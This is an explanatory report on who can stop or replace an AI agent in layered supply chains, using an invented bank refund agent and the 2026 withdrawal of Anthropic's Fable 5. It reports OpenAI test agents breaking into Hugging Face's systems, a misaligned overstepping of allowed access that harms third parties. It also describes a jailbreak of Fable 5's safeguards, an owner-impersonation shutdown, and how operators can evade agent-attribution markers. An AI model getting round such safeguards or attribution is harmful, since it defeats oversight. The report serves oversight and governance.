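# Who can shut down an AI agent: stop and switch-over control in layered AI supply chains, and what bank supervision offers

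## The layers behind an AI agent, and the two controls at issue

An AI agent is a software system that uses a language model to carry out tasks. Besides producing text, it can use tools to change things in other computer systems. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, divides tools into perception tools that read data, reasoning tools that analyse it, and action tools that alter something outside the model, for instance by editing a file or sending an email. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the tools and the code that connects them to the model "scaffolding". Stein counted 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. Of these, 67% were for software development, so agents that handle customers' money are still fairly unusual, at least judging by the tools in public repositories.

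The language model in such a system cannot act by itself. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that a model asked to send an email only produces a request, and a separate program, which holds the password to the mail account, sends the email. That program is conventional software, and whoever controls it can close the account or cut the connection regardless of what the model produces. Shutting down an agent might therefore be easy for a company that had built the whole system itself. But most companies buy the program from one firm and the model from another, often through a third, and they still have to answer to customers and regulators for what the assembled system does.

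### The chain behind one agent

The example from here on is an invented bank that uses an agent to handle refund disputes. When a customer complains that a shop charged her card twice, the agent reads the complaint, looks up the payments, and then refunds the money, refuses, or hands the case to a member of staff. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses an agent in its own operations. It is also the accountable party, the one that law or a supervisor holds answerable for what the agent does. The meaning of "deployer" varies. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls the bank the "user" and keeps "deployer" for firms in the middle of the chain that adapt a model for a particular purpose.

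The next layer up is the software firm that sold the agent. It supplies the program that runs the model and connects it to the invented bank's payment records. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025, 13 of which were platforms on which a business sets up agents for its own workflows. It describes the agents built this way as a joint product that neither side fully controls, because the seller cannot anticipate every use and the customer cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. The customer does not always choose the model either. Nine of the 30 agents explicitly let users pick among model providers, while HubSpot's Breeze, one of the business platforms, selects the model automatically and supports only OpenAI's models.

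The software firm in the example uses a model hosted elsewhere rather than running it on its own machines. It sends each dispute over the internet to a cloud provider, whose service passes the text to the model and returns the output. Some firms add a gateway at this point, a service that routes requests to one or more models. In one unusual case, ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, used OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud business (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*).

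The next layer behind the cloud provider is the model developer, the company that trained the model. Nearly all of the 30 agents in the index relied on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The invented bank has a contract only with the software firm. The cloud provider and the model developer are its fourth parties, meaning suppliers of its supplier.

Data centres and chipmakers are further up still. If a data centre goes offline, the agent stops at once, whereas a chip shortage acts slowly by limiting how much capacity anyone can add. Governments have power at every layer, though it is seldom the same government at each. ByteDance's plan to buy about $14 billion of Nvidia chips in 2026, which is also in the data of Cen and colleagues, depended on whether Nvidia could get permission to sell them in China. In June 2026 a US export-control order led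 Anthropic to withdraw two models from every customer. The invented bank's refund agent could therefore stop because of a decision made in a country where the bank does no business.

These layers are roles, and one company may fill several of them. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) describe a chain in which a single provider hosts the finished application, supplies an AI service to another company in the chain, and rents infrastructure to a third company. If a deployer replaces one supplier, the new supplier may still depend on the same company.

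### Stop control and switch-over control

Stop control is the practical ability to halt an agent's actions in time. Suppose the invented bank's agent starts approving every claim, at ten a minute, and staff need ninety minutes to reach someone at the software firm who can turn it off. By then the agent has paid 900 refunds. Turning off the model may not be enough either, because, as Perez notes, a halted agent leaves behind tasks already scheduled and instructions already sent, and someone has to close each of them.

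Switch-over control is the practical ability to move the agent's work to another model, another supplier or people within a tolerable time. A deployer can easily have one control without the other. The invented bank's own technicians might be able to revoke the agent's access to the payment system within a minute, but the bank might have nobody left who knows how to settle a dispute by hand. Complaints would pile up as soon as the agent stopped, which gives managers a reason to let an agent they doubt run a little longer. If the bank can start a replacement but can't stop the old agent, both may pay the same customer.

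Cobbe and colleagues observe that providers of AI services reserve the right in their contracts to change, withdraw or cancel a product at will. This right gives a provider stop control over the agent, whatever the deployer wishes. If the provider uses it, only switch-over control can still help the invented bank's customers.

### The right to stop, the ability, and the knowledge

Stop control, so defined, is an ability. Discussions of "kill switches" tend to run it together with the legal right to have an agent halted and with the knowledge that it needs halting. Perez, a law professor, pulls these apart. His framework asks what it is technically possible to interrupt, who has the authority to do it, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence. (The last two are both matters of knowledge, and the simpler threefold division will do here.)

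At the invented bank, the three could easily belong to different people or firms. The contract might give the bank the right to demand a suspension, but only an engineer at the software firm could carry it out. The first person to notice a problem might be a complaints clerk who sees the wrong refunds but has no authority over technology, or a researcher at the model developer who finds a fault in the model but doesn't know that a bank uses it to settle disputes.

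Actual incidents also show the right, ability and knowledge needed to stop an agent being separated. Perez recounts a case in which a stranger with no right to shut down an agent did so by changing his display name to match its owner's and telling it to shut itself down. He then also held its administrator privileges. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. People can also fail to act when they have the right, ability and knowledge. At a station near Boston in February 2026, for more than twenty minutes, riders walked past a man caught in an escalator, although any of them could have pressed the marked stop button beside him.

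Perez also looked for the missing element in a larger record, the AI Incident Database, which is a public collection of reported harms. He had language models from two laboratories code some 1,400 entries and kept 1,213 for analysis. No stop occurred in roughly 80% of these, but that figure probably makes stopping look rarer than it is, because a collection of reported harms tends to miss cases in which somebody stopped the system early. Where a stop was possible but did not occur, the missing element for informational, economic and societal harms was mostly legal or institutional, meaning that some practical means of intervening existed but no one had clear authority to use it. For physical harms and agentic systems, it was mostly technical capacity. The invented bank's agent fits both descriptions, since it would cause economic harm by acting on its own, so neither gap can be ruled out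 in advance.

### Which companies the chains run through

A deployer that wanted to know who holds these controls would need a map of its supply chain. Cen and colleagues published a map of the whole industry in November 2026, in which each point is an organisation and each line is a relationship such as a supply deal, an investment or a partnership. They began with 36 large model providers, ran Google searches on each of them month by month from November 2022 to October 2026, and used a language model to extract the relationships described in the resulting pages. This gave them more than 13,000 documents and about 9,700 organisations and other actors. For most of the analysis, they kept only the 4,520 actors that appeared at least three times.

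Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have the most ties. To look for chokepoints, Cen and colleagues used an algorithm to group closely linked organisations into clusters, then counted each company's partners outside its cluster. The same five companies lead that count, with Google at 574 and Anthropic, the lowest of the five, at 350. When only ties that concern models are included, OpenAI comes first, followed by Google and Anthropic. Cen and colleagues infer that the network is sensitive to the failure of these companies. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, ranks highest on a separate score of how far upstream a company is in supply relationships.

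They also found that the part of the network that concerns models contains 1,204 companies but is about as concentrated as a network of 28 companies with equal shares. The evidence on whether concentration is rising is more mixed than their conclusion suggests. The share of ties held by the top tenth of companies has grown since late 2023, which suggests rising concentration, but the equivalent number of companies with equal shares has also grown, which suggests the opposite.

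The map's individual entries look fairly sound. In a hand check of 50 relationships, 45 were right on all five details examined, four had sources that could no longer be checked, and one had a wrong status. The rankings are less reliable, because all fifteen of the most connected organisations were among the 36 names that started the search, so the method favoured them. TSMC was not one of the 36, which makes its position more informative. The map counts only reported relationships, and it gives a large supply contract no more weight than a small one. A "chokepoint" here is a company that bridges many clusters, and the data cannot show whether it could cut the others off or how soon they could replace it.

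The larger difficulty for a single deployer is that public documents leave out private deals. The hypothetical bank would want to know which model its software firm uses for refund disputes, and whether the firm has arranged a second one in case the first becomes unavailable, but those details are in contracts that can't be found through a search engine.

### The accountability horizon

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which a company cannot see. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those partners deal with, but it may know nothing about the companies further along the chain. The invented bank can see its software firm and probably the cloud provider, but it may not know who developed the model.

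The horizon also works in the other direction. A model developer may not know what its customers' customers do with the model, and the people who use it typically cannot examine it or learn much about how the developer tested it. Assessing risk requires both kinds of knowledge, and Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no company in the chain has enough of both to do it reliably. The same gaps in knowledge complicate a stop. A developer that retires a model on short notice might not know that a bank's refunds depend on it, and the bank might not know whom to call.

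The suppliers within the horizon also change. In 2023 Cobbe and colleagues described OpenAI's commercial services as available only through Microsoft's cloud. In 2026 data from Cen and colleagues, OpenAI also serves its models through Google's cloud. With agents, such changes may take seconds rather than years. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, expect agents to find and select outside services during a task, so the chain may differ from one task to the next. A list of suppliers drawn up when the invented bank signed its contract would not include services found this way. Cobbe and colleagues suggest several ways of seeing further along the chain, including tracking how data flows between companies and creating legal duties to disclose supply arrangements. They also mention "know your customer" checks like those banks perform, but warn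 that these reveal only a step or two of the chain.

### Why bank supervision is the comparison

Banks have long outsourced payment processing and record-keeping, and supervisors have long held them responsible for the outsourced work. In Britain, named senior managers are responsible too. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), in application since January 2025, also requires financial firms to have exit plans for the technology services that support their most important functions. This approach may not carry over to agents. Reed and colleagues argue that such regulation assumes firms know their risks and can control them, and that autonomous AI bought through a supply chain weakens both assumptions. They would keep the bank primarily responsible and add duties for developers and integrators in proportion to what each knows and controls. (Microsoft funded their work, though the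 proposal would put new duties on companies like Microsoft.) The banking rules are worth examining because they try to solve the problem differently, by requiring the responsible firm to obtain the information and contract rights it lacks and to prepare to leave its supplier.

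## Where an agent can be stopped and who holds each stop

Before a bank can bargain for a contract right to stop its agent, it has to know where the agent can be stopped. The invented bank's refund agent can be stopped in at least seven places, from the program that requests the refunds back to the model behind it. The bank holds only two of these stops outright. The count excludes messages telling the model to halt, because a stop that depends on the model following an instruction is weaker than one that does not.

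### Stops close to the refunds

The most direct stop is to end the process, the running program that sends disputes to the model and acts on the model's replies. Whoever runs the machine can do this in seconds. In the example that is the software firm, though a bank that ran the program on its own servers would hold this stop itself. Ending the process halts every dispute in progress, including those the agent was handling correctly, but it doesn't cancel refunds that the payment system has already accepted. Many business programs restart automatically after a crash, so an engineer has to turn off the restart as well. The program may also lose track of where it was, for example if it is stopped after sending a refund but before marking the case as closed.

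The bank's own technicians can instead revoke the agent's credentials for the payment system. This takes a minute, but it may take much longer to have any effect. Login services usually give a program an access token, a digital pass with an expiry time. A system that accepts the token often checks only whether it has expired, not whether an administrator has since disabled the account.

When an administrator deactivates an application in Entra, Microsoft's login service for businesses, for example, the application can get no new tokens, but according to Microsoft its existing tokens last until they expire. That means 60 or 90 minutes, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026). Microsoft also offers a faster method, continuous access evaluation, in which Entra signals other systems as soon as someone disables an account. The signal should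 arrive almost at once, though Microsoft warns that it can take up to 15 minutes.

For software accounts, fast revocation works only on requests to Microsoft Graph, the company's interface to its own business services, and only for programs whose developers have opted in, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*. A bank's payment system would probably fall outside it. Tokens that support fast revocation can also be valid for up to 28 hours, because a signal is supposed to end them before they expire, as Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) explains. If the signal doesn't arrive, the agent may keep its access for longer than it would have with an ordinary token. Microsoft also notes that Entra cannot directly revoke a session that another application has opened for itself; that application has to end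 it.

An administrator also has to choose how many agents to shut off. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes switches for a single agent and for a "blueprint", the template behind a group of agents. To block every agent in the organisation, an administrator applies three separate policies, which cover agents logging in as themselves, agents using user accounts, and people signing in to agents. Microsoft recommends first trying these policies in a mode that only reports what they would block, which is sensible in normal conditions but delays the block during an incident. Some older agents have no agent identity and appear as ordinary applications, so a block on all agent identities could miss them.

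Revoking credentials also causes problems when the agent has none of its own. Elsayed and Jones (2026) report in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, based on ten interviews with AI governance practitioners and a survey of 370 executives, that company agents usually run with the permissions of whoever created them. If a payments manager at the invented bank had built the agent under her own login, revoking that login would lock her out just when her colleagues needed her.

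The bank can also leave the agent logged in and block its tools or limit its payments. A rule in the payment system that refuses refunds from this agent takes effect at the next refund, even if the agent still holds valid tokens. If the average refund is £60, a ceiling of £100 per refund would let most of a faulty run through, whereas a ceiling on the total paid in any hour would stop the refunds once they reached it. Meanwhile, the agent keeps reading complaints and may keep writing to customers, promising some of them refunds that never arrive.

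### Stops that suppliers control

Many sellers give customers a console, a control page for managing their agents, but the seller decides what its controls do. Microsoft, for example, lets a customer's administrators block, unblock or delete agents from a central registry. When it introduced a block for SharePoint agents in 2025, the block affected only Copilot Chat, and the agents remained available in OneDrive, SharePoint and Teams, according to Microsoft's *Manage SharePoint agents in Copilot Control System*. Deleting an agent can be worse than blocking it, because Microsoft also deletes the associated files and cannot restore them, and a bank would want those files to work out which refunds were wrong.

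Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they studied. They found none for four agents that act autonomously (Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n). On some business platforms, the only options were to stop all agents or retract the deployment. They used public information and did not test the products, so some agents may have an undocumented way to stop them.

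The next stop is the model access key, the password that the software firm's program sends with each request to the model. The software firm or the cloud provider can revoke it, probably within minutes. If the software firm uses one key for all its customers, revoking it also stops other banks' agents. The program itself keeps running and still has access to the payment system. If the program uses a gateway with a backup model, the gateway may treat the revoked key as an outage and send the next dispute to the backup.

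Suspending the account goes further because it disables every key the software firm holds with that supplier. The cloud provider or the model developer can do this without consulting the hypothetical bank. Withdrawing the model affects every customer at once, and a government may order it, as happened in June 2026.

| Stop | Holder in the example | Speed | Scope | What keeps running | What remains half done |
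|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the process | Software firm | Seconds, after reaching an engineer | All disputes in that program | Payment queue; automatic restarts | Refunds paid on cases still marked open |
| Revoke credentials | Bank | From almost at once to 90 minutes or more | One agent, a group or all agents | The program; unexpired tokens | Approved refunds the agent can't send |
| Block tools or limit payments | Bank | The next payment | One type of action, or a total amount | Reading complaints and writing to customers | Promises of refunds that don't arrive |
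| Disable in the seller's console | Bank's administrator, if the seller provides a switch | Depends on the product | One agent, or sometimes all | Payment queue; sometimes the agent in other applications | Open cases, and their records if someone deletes the agent |
| Revoke the model access key | Software firm or cloud provider | Minutes | Every agent using the key | The program, its payment access and any backup model | Disputes awaiting the model's output |
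| Suspend the account | Cloud provider or model developer | Minutes after the decision | All the software firm's products on that account | As above | Open cases at all the firm's customers |
| Withdraw the model | Model developer, or a government by order | At once or after notice | Every customer of the model | Customers' programs and their payment queues | Open cases at every customer |

The credential times come from the Microsoft examples. The other speeds are estimates based on how such systems usually work, and a bank would have to time its own systems.

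### Downloadable models

The last three rows of the table assume that the model runs on a supplier's machines. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. The developer then has no access key to revoke and cannot stop the copies itself, though its licence might give it a legal right to demand that a user stop running the model.

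Who can stop a model with public weights depends on who runs the copy. If the hypothetical bank ran a downloaded model on its own servers, it could shut the model down itself, and no developer could withdraw it. If the software firm rented the same model from a hosting company, that company could still cut off access. The bank would therefore need to ask where the model runs as well as whether its weights are public. Running everything in-house also removes a safeguard, because no model supplier could step in if the bank's staff missed a fault or lost control of the server.

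### Why stopping the model is not stopping the task

Other systems can still carry out instructions that the model sent before it was stopped. The invented bank's payment system may hold several hundred approved refunds for the next batch, and it will pay them unless someone freezes the queue. Similarly, any scheduled job that holds a valid long-lived credential can keep using it after the model is stopped.

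Work that the agent has handed to other agents is harder to stop. Suppose the refund agent asked a shop's agent to cancel an order, and the shop's agent passed the request to a delivery company. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi and Karim, 2026) explains that under Agent2Agent, a widely used standard for such exchanges, an agent knows only its immediate caller. A request it passes on carries neither the original sender's identity nor the history of the delegation. The delivery company would therefore have no easy way to tell that the cancellation began with an agent the bank has since shut down. Standards exist for recording the full chain, but the agent protocols make them optional.

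One practitioner whom Elsayed and Jones interviewed asked, "Where's the kill switch in the chain?" Their interviewees also feared agents with write access (permission to change records), because some of the resulting harm cannot be undone. A deleted database may be lost permanently, whereas a bank can at least ask customers to return a mistaken refund, though some will have spent it.

Restarting is also risky, because if the agent paid a refund but stopped before closing the case, a replacement agent or a member of staff may pay it again. The usual protection is to give each refund a unique reference and have the payment system reject duplicates. For the same reason, the bank should first block payments and freeze the queue, then save the program's records, and only then end the program.

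### What a slow stop costs

The cost of a delay can be estimated with a simple formula:

Loss = actions per minute × average value × (detection + decision + propagation time) + queued actions × average value

Detection time runs from the first wrong action until someone notices it. Decision time runs from then until someone with authority orders a stop. Propagation time runs from the order until it takes effect.

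Suppose a fault makes the invented bank's agent approve every claim, so that it pays 40 refunds a minute at an average of £60 each. Staff notice after 10 minutes, decide after another 5, and block the agent's payments 2 minutes later. In those 17 minutes the agent pays out £40,800. Another 300 queued refunds still go out after the block, which adds £18,000 and brings the loss to £58,800. If the bank cannot block the payments itself and must wait another 60 minutes for its supplier to do it, the loss is £202,800.

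A stop must also take effect quickly. If the bank revoked the agent's credentials but the existing token stayed valid for another 60 minutes, instead of the 2 minutes assumed earlier, the loss would be £198,000, almost as much as waiting for the supplier. Freezing the queue in time would save £18,000 in every version. A limit of £12,000 in any hour, enforced by the payment system, would keep the loss over the 17 minutes to £12,000, provided staff cleared the queue before the limit allowed more payments.

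The formula counts every refund as wrong and unrecoverable, so it gives an upper estimate for these inputs. But the inputs may be optimistic. Staufer and colleagues found that 12 of the 30 agents they studied offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit. At £2,400 a minute, an extra half hour before anyone notices would cost £72,000.

Decision time depends on whether anyone knows who may order the stop. Microsoft separates an agent's owner, who handles its technical administration, from its sponsor, who is accountable for its purpose and lifecycle decisions. If only the sponsor may order a stop and only the owner knows how to carry it out, the bank has to reach both. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) argues that effective oversight requires procedures as well as ability, knowledge and authority, and that another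 company may hold the logs a supervisor needs. Corporate Compliance Insights argues that banks must assign the authority before an incident, since a model can repeat one fault across thousands of decisions before anyone sees the pattern.

### How many banks could stop a model

Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells compliance software and services to banks, asked survey respondents which area of AI risk their bank was least prepared for. Wolters Kluwer (2026) reported that 37.83% chose regulatory reporting of an AI failure and 34.35% chose kill-switch protocols. The widely reported figure of 72% is the sum of the two. The headline of Crosman (2026), *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, overstates the finding by presenting that sum as the share of banks that lack these controls.

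About 79 of the 230 respondents (34%) named kill switches as their bank's weakest area. The share of banks with no kill switch could be higher or lower than that. The 34% would include a bank with a mediocre kill switch and good preparation elsewhere, but would leave out a bank that has no kill switch and is even worse at reporting.

The survey also can't support a claim about 72% of banks, because the respondents were individual US banking professionals, and several could work at the same bank. Their banks ranged from under $1 billion to over $50 billion in assets. Wolters Kluwer's *About the Index* does not explain how the company recruited them. The survey is still decent evidence that many bankers worry about shutting down AI.

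ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and security professionals, asked in its 2026 poll how quickly respondents' organisations could halt an AI system after a security incident. *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* reports that 56% did not know and 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports that only 12% said their organisation had a documented shutdown process and tested it regularly. Among European respondents, ISACA found that 21% thought they could halt a system within half an hour.

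These answers cover many industries and all kinds of AI systems, and they report what people believe rather than the results of timed drills. Still, they suggest that the invented bank's faster case is unusual. In that case, the bank stops the agent itself 7 minutes after its staff notice the fault, compared with 67 minutes if it waits for the supplier.

### When an outsider sees the harm

In the cases so far, the bank knew that the faulty agent was its own, but someone outside the chain may see the harm first. Suppose the refund agent checks orders on a shop's website, and a fault makes it send so many requests that the site slows down. The shop can try to block the traffic, but it may not know which company to call. Only 7 of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined publish stable identifying details that a website can check, and 6 present themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers.

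In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) call finding the responsible operator "agent attribution". This is difficult because the victim sees the agent's actions but not the account behind them, while the company hosting the model sees the account and the model requests but not what the agent does elsewhere. Hugging Face was in the victim's position during the July 2026 break-in.

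In their method, an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, plants a marker where the agent will read it. This might be an unusual reference code on the shop's order page. When the agent reads the page, its next request to the model includes the code. The authorised body gives the hosting company the code and the approximate time, and the company searches its logs for a match. The company can then warn the account holder, or slow, suspend or terminate the account.

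Exact codes worked almost perfectly in tests when they reached the model, but a malicious operator can remove them by rewording everything the agent reads. To handle this, Chocron and colleagues used combinations of ordinary features, such as a customer's tone or a page's layout. With five features per test, the method recovered about 96% to 97% of marked sessions. It also wrongly matched 1.5% of unmarked conversations, 3.6% of unmarked hacking sessions and 10.6% of unmarked web pages. An operator who knew the full list of possible features could cut recovery in conversations to 19%.

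If a large model provider had 100,000 conversations active in the search window, a 1.5% error rate would produce about 1,500 false matches. Stricter settings cut the rate to 0.2%, or about 200 false matches, but found only 79% of marked conversations. Someone would have to review the matches before suspending anybody. The method also needs the hosting company's cooperation, and it does not cover models that operators run on their own machines.

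In the invented bank's chain, a successful search would probably lead to the software firm, because its account pays for the model. The shop would still be one step away from the bank. If the hosting company suspended the software firm's account to protect the shop, it would also halt the refund agents of the firm's other customers.

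## When a model developer or a government withdraws a model

Withdrawing a model from all its customers at once has the widest reach of any stop. Anthropic did this on the evening of Friday 12 June 2026, after an order from the US Commerce Department. The order affected two models, of which only Fable 5 was available for anyone to buy. For nearly three weeks, deployers could not run Fable 5, whatever their contracts allowed.

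### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 came with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work.

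Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models, found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and spoke to the Treasury Secretary the same day.

Accounts of the next morning differ. An administration official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model voluntarily. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat.

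The US government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. American citizens could still legally use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5. An order aimed at some customers may therefore stop every customer's agents if the supplier cannot identify which customers it covers.

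Buying the model through another company did not protect customers. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces a notice in which Amazon's cloud business told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions". Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, in a letter of 26 June quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list had more than 100 organisations, all American. Fable 5 stayed barred, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

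Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Lutnick said the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or if circumstances changed.

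Fable 5 returned with a new Anthropic classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, and Anthropic sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. A deployer that had tested its agent on the original Fable 5 would have had reason to test it again.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

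Lutnick's letter cited national security. Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials also blamed Anthropic's response to the jailbreak. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model.

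Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. It said the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and that the flaws the model found were minor and already known. The company also argued that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly every new release. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

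Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an interest in that result. But Katie Moussouris, a security executive who received Amazon's report from Anthropic, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

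The government's technical case is harder to judge because officials have not set it out in public. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks, not a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision, which he said the law did not require. On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right that this jailbreak exposed nothing new. The government's broader worry was more reasonable. Anthropic itself rated the model behind Fable 5's safeguards better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws, so a wider bypass could have done real damage.

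Government testing before release had not protected customers either. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government, which approved its deployment.

### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department acted through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department has often sent such letters to firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The department had never used one to bar every foreign national from a product.

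The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence users. The firm finds a factual basis for the military intelligence concern but no precedent for using the regulation to require a licence worldwide, since it is tied to particular countries.

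A more basic difficulty is that the model never leaves the supplier's computers. A user sends text and gets text back. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But the Commerce Department wrote in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, and in three older opinions it treated the remote use of cloud software as outside its rules. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

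The department's best reply may be that a rival can acquire some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights, by training its own model on that model's answers, a technique called distillation. According to the Harvard essay, this is probably not enough. The deemed-export rules exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can work backwards from it to the source code.

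No court settled the legal question. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers and relies on Canadian developers, sued the government on 23 June. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The government may therefore try the same method again, and Kessler told Congress that developers now know the government has "tools at our disposal". For a deployer, the speed matters more than the legal question, because Anthropic obeyed in under five hours and the first lawsuit took eleven days to file.

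### What notice customers had and what they fell back on

Customers had no notice of the withdrawal. The order was private, and most customers first learned of it from Anthropic's public statement, which said the company had to disable the models "abruptly". When it was 10 p.m. in Washington, it was 3 a.m. on Saturday for a bank in London.

What happened next depended on the firm that sold the agent. Notion, which makes workplace software, switched customers' agents from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, according to its status notice in Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026). GitHub (2026), the software development platform, removed Fable 5 from its coding assistant and told users that other Claude models were still available. At Netlify, a web hosting company, requests to Fable 5 through its gateway failed, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). LLM Gateway, another routing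 service, described a suspension of Fable 5 that it attributed to a usage-policy matter with Anthropic. It said that requests naming the model got a clear error message and that automatic routing skipped the model.

Suppose the invented bank's refund agent had been running on Fable 5. If its software firm worked like Netlify's gateway, disputes would have piled up from early Saturday. If the firm worked like Notion, bank staff might have learned on Monday that a model they had never tested had been settling disputes all weekend. In that second case, the agent would have stayed in service, but the software firm would have used the switch-over control while the bank remained responsible for the refunds. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's advice to customers, says companies should check before switching whether validation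 procedures or industry rules require a review, but an automatic switch leaves no time for that check.

Opus 4.8 was also a fallback from the same developer. Anthropic's status page recorded raised error rates on Opus 4.8 a little over an hour after the suspension, and again on 15 and 16 June (IsDown, 2026). Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reports another episode of about 40 minutes early on 17 June. Anthropic did not attribute the errors to traffic displaced from Fable 5, and several of its models had shown similar errors in the days before the withdrawal. Whatever the cause, the invented bank would have had an unreliable fallback.

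There is no good evidence on how deployers coped overall. The public record is mainly short status notices and Legion's lawsuit, and no survey shows how many agents ran on Fable 5, how long they were down, or whether their substitutes did the work as well. Legion's complaint, quoted in The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", but a company seeking an injunction has an incentive to describe the harm in strong terms. The UK's AI Security Institute also lost access while it was testing the models. Since Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, few firms can have moved important work to it.

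The outcome would have been different with an older model. If the invented bank's agent had stopped for 19 days and staff could settle only a fifth of each day's disputes by hand, the bank would have built up a backlog of about 15 days' worth of disputes. A contract would not have shortened the wait. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, but Legion's complaint accepted that Anthropic had acted only because the government ordered it to.

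### The supplier as a security risk

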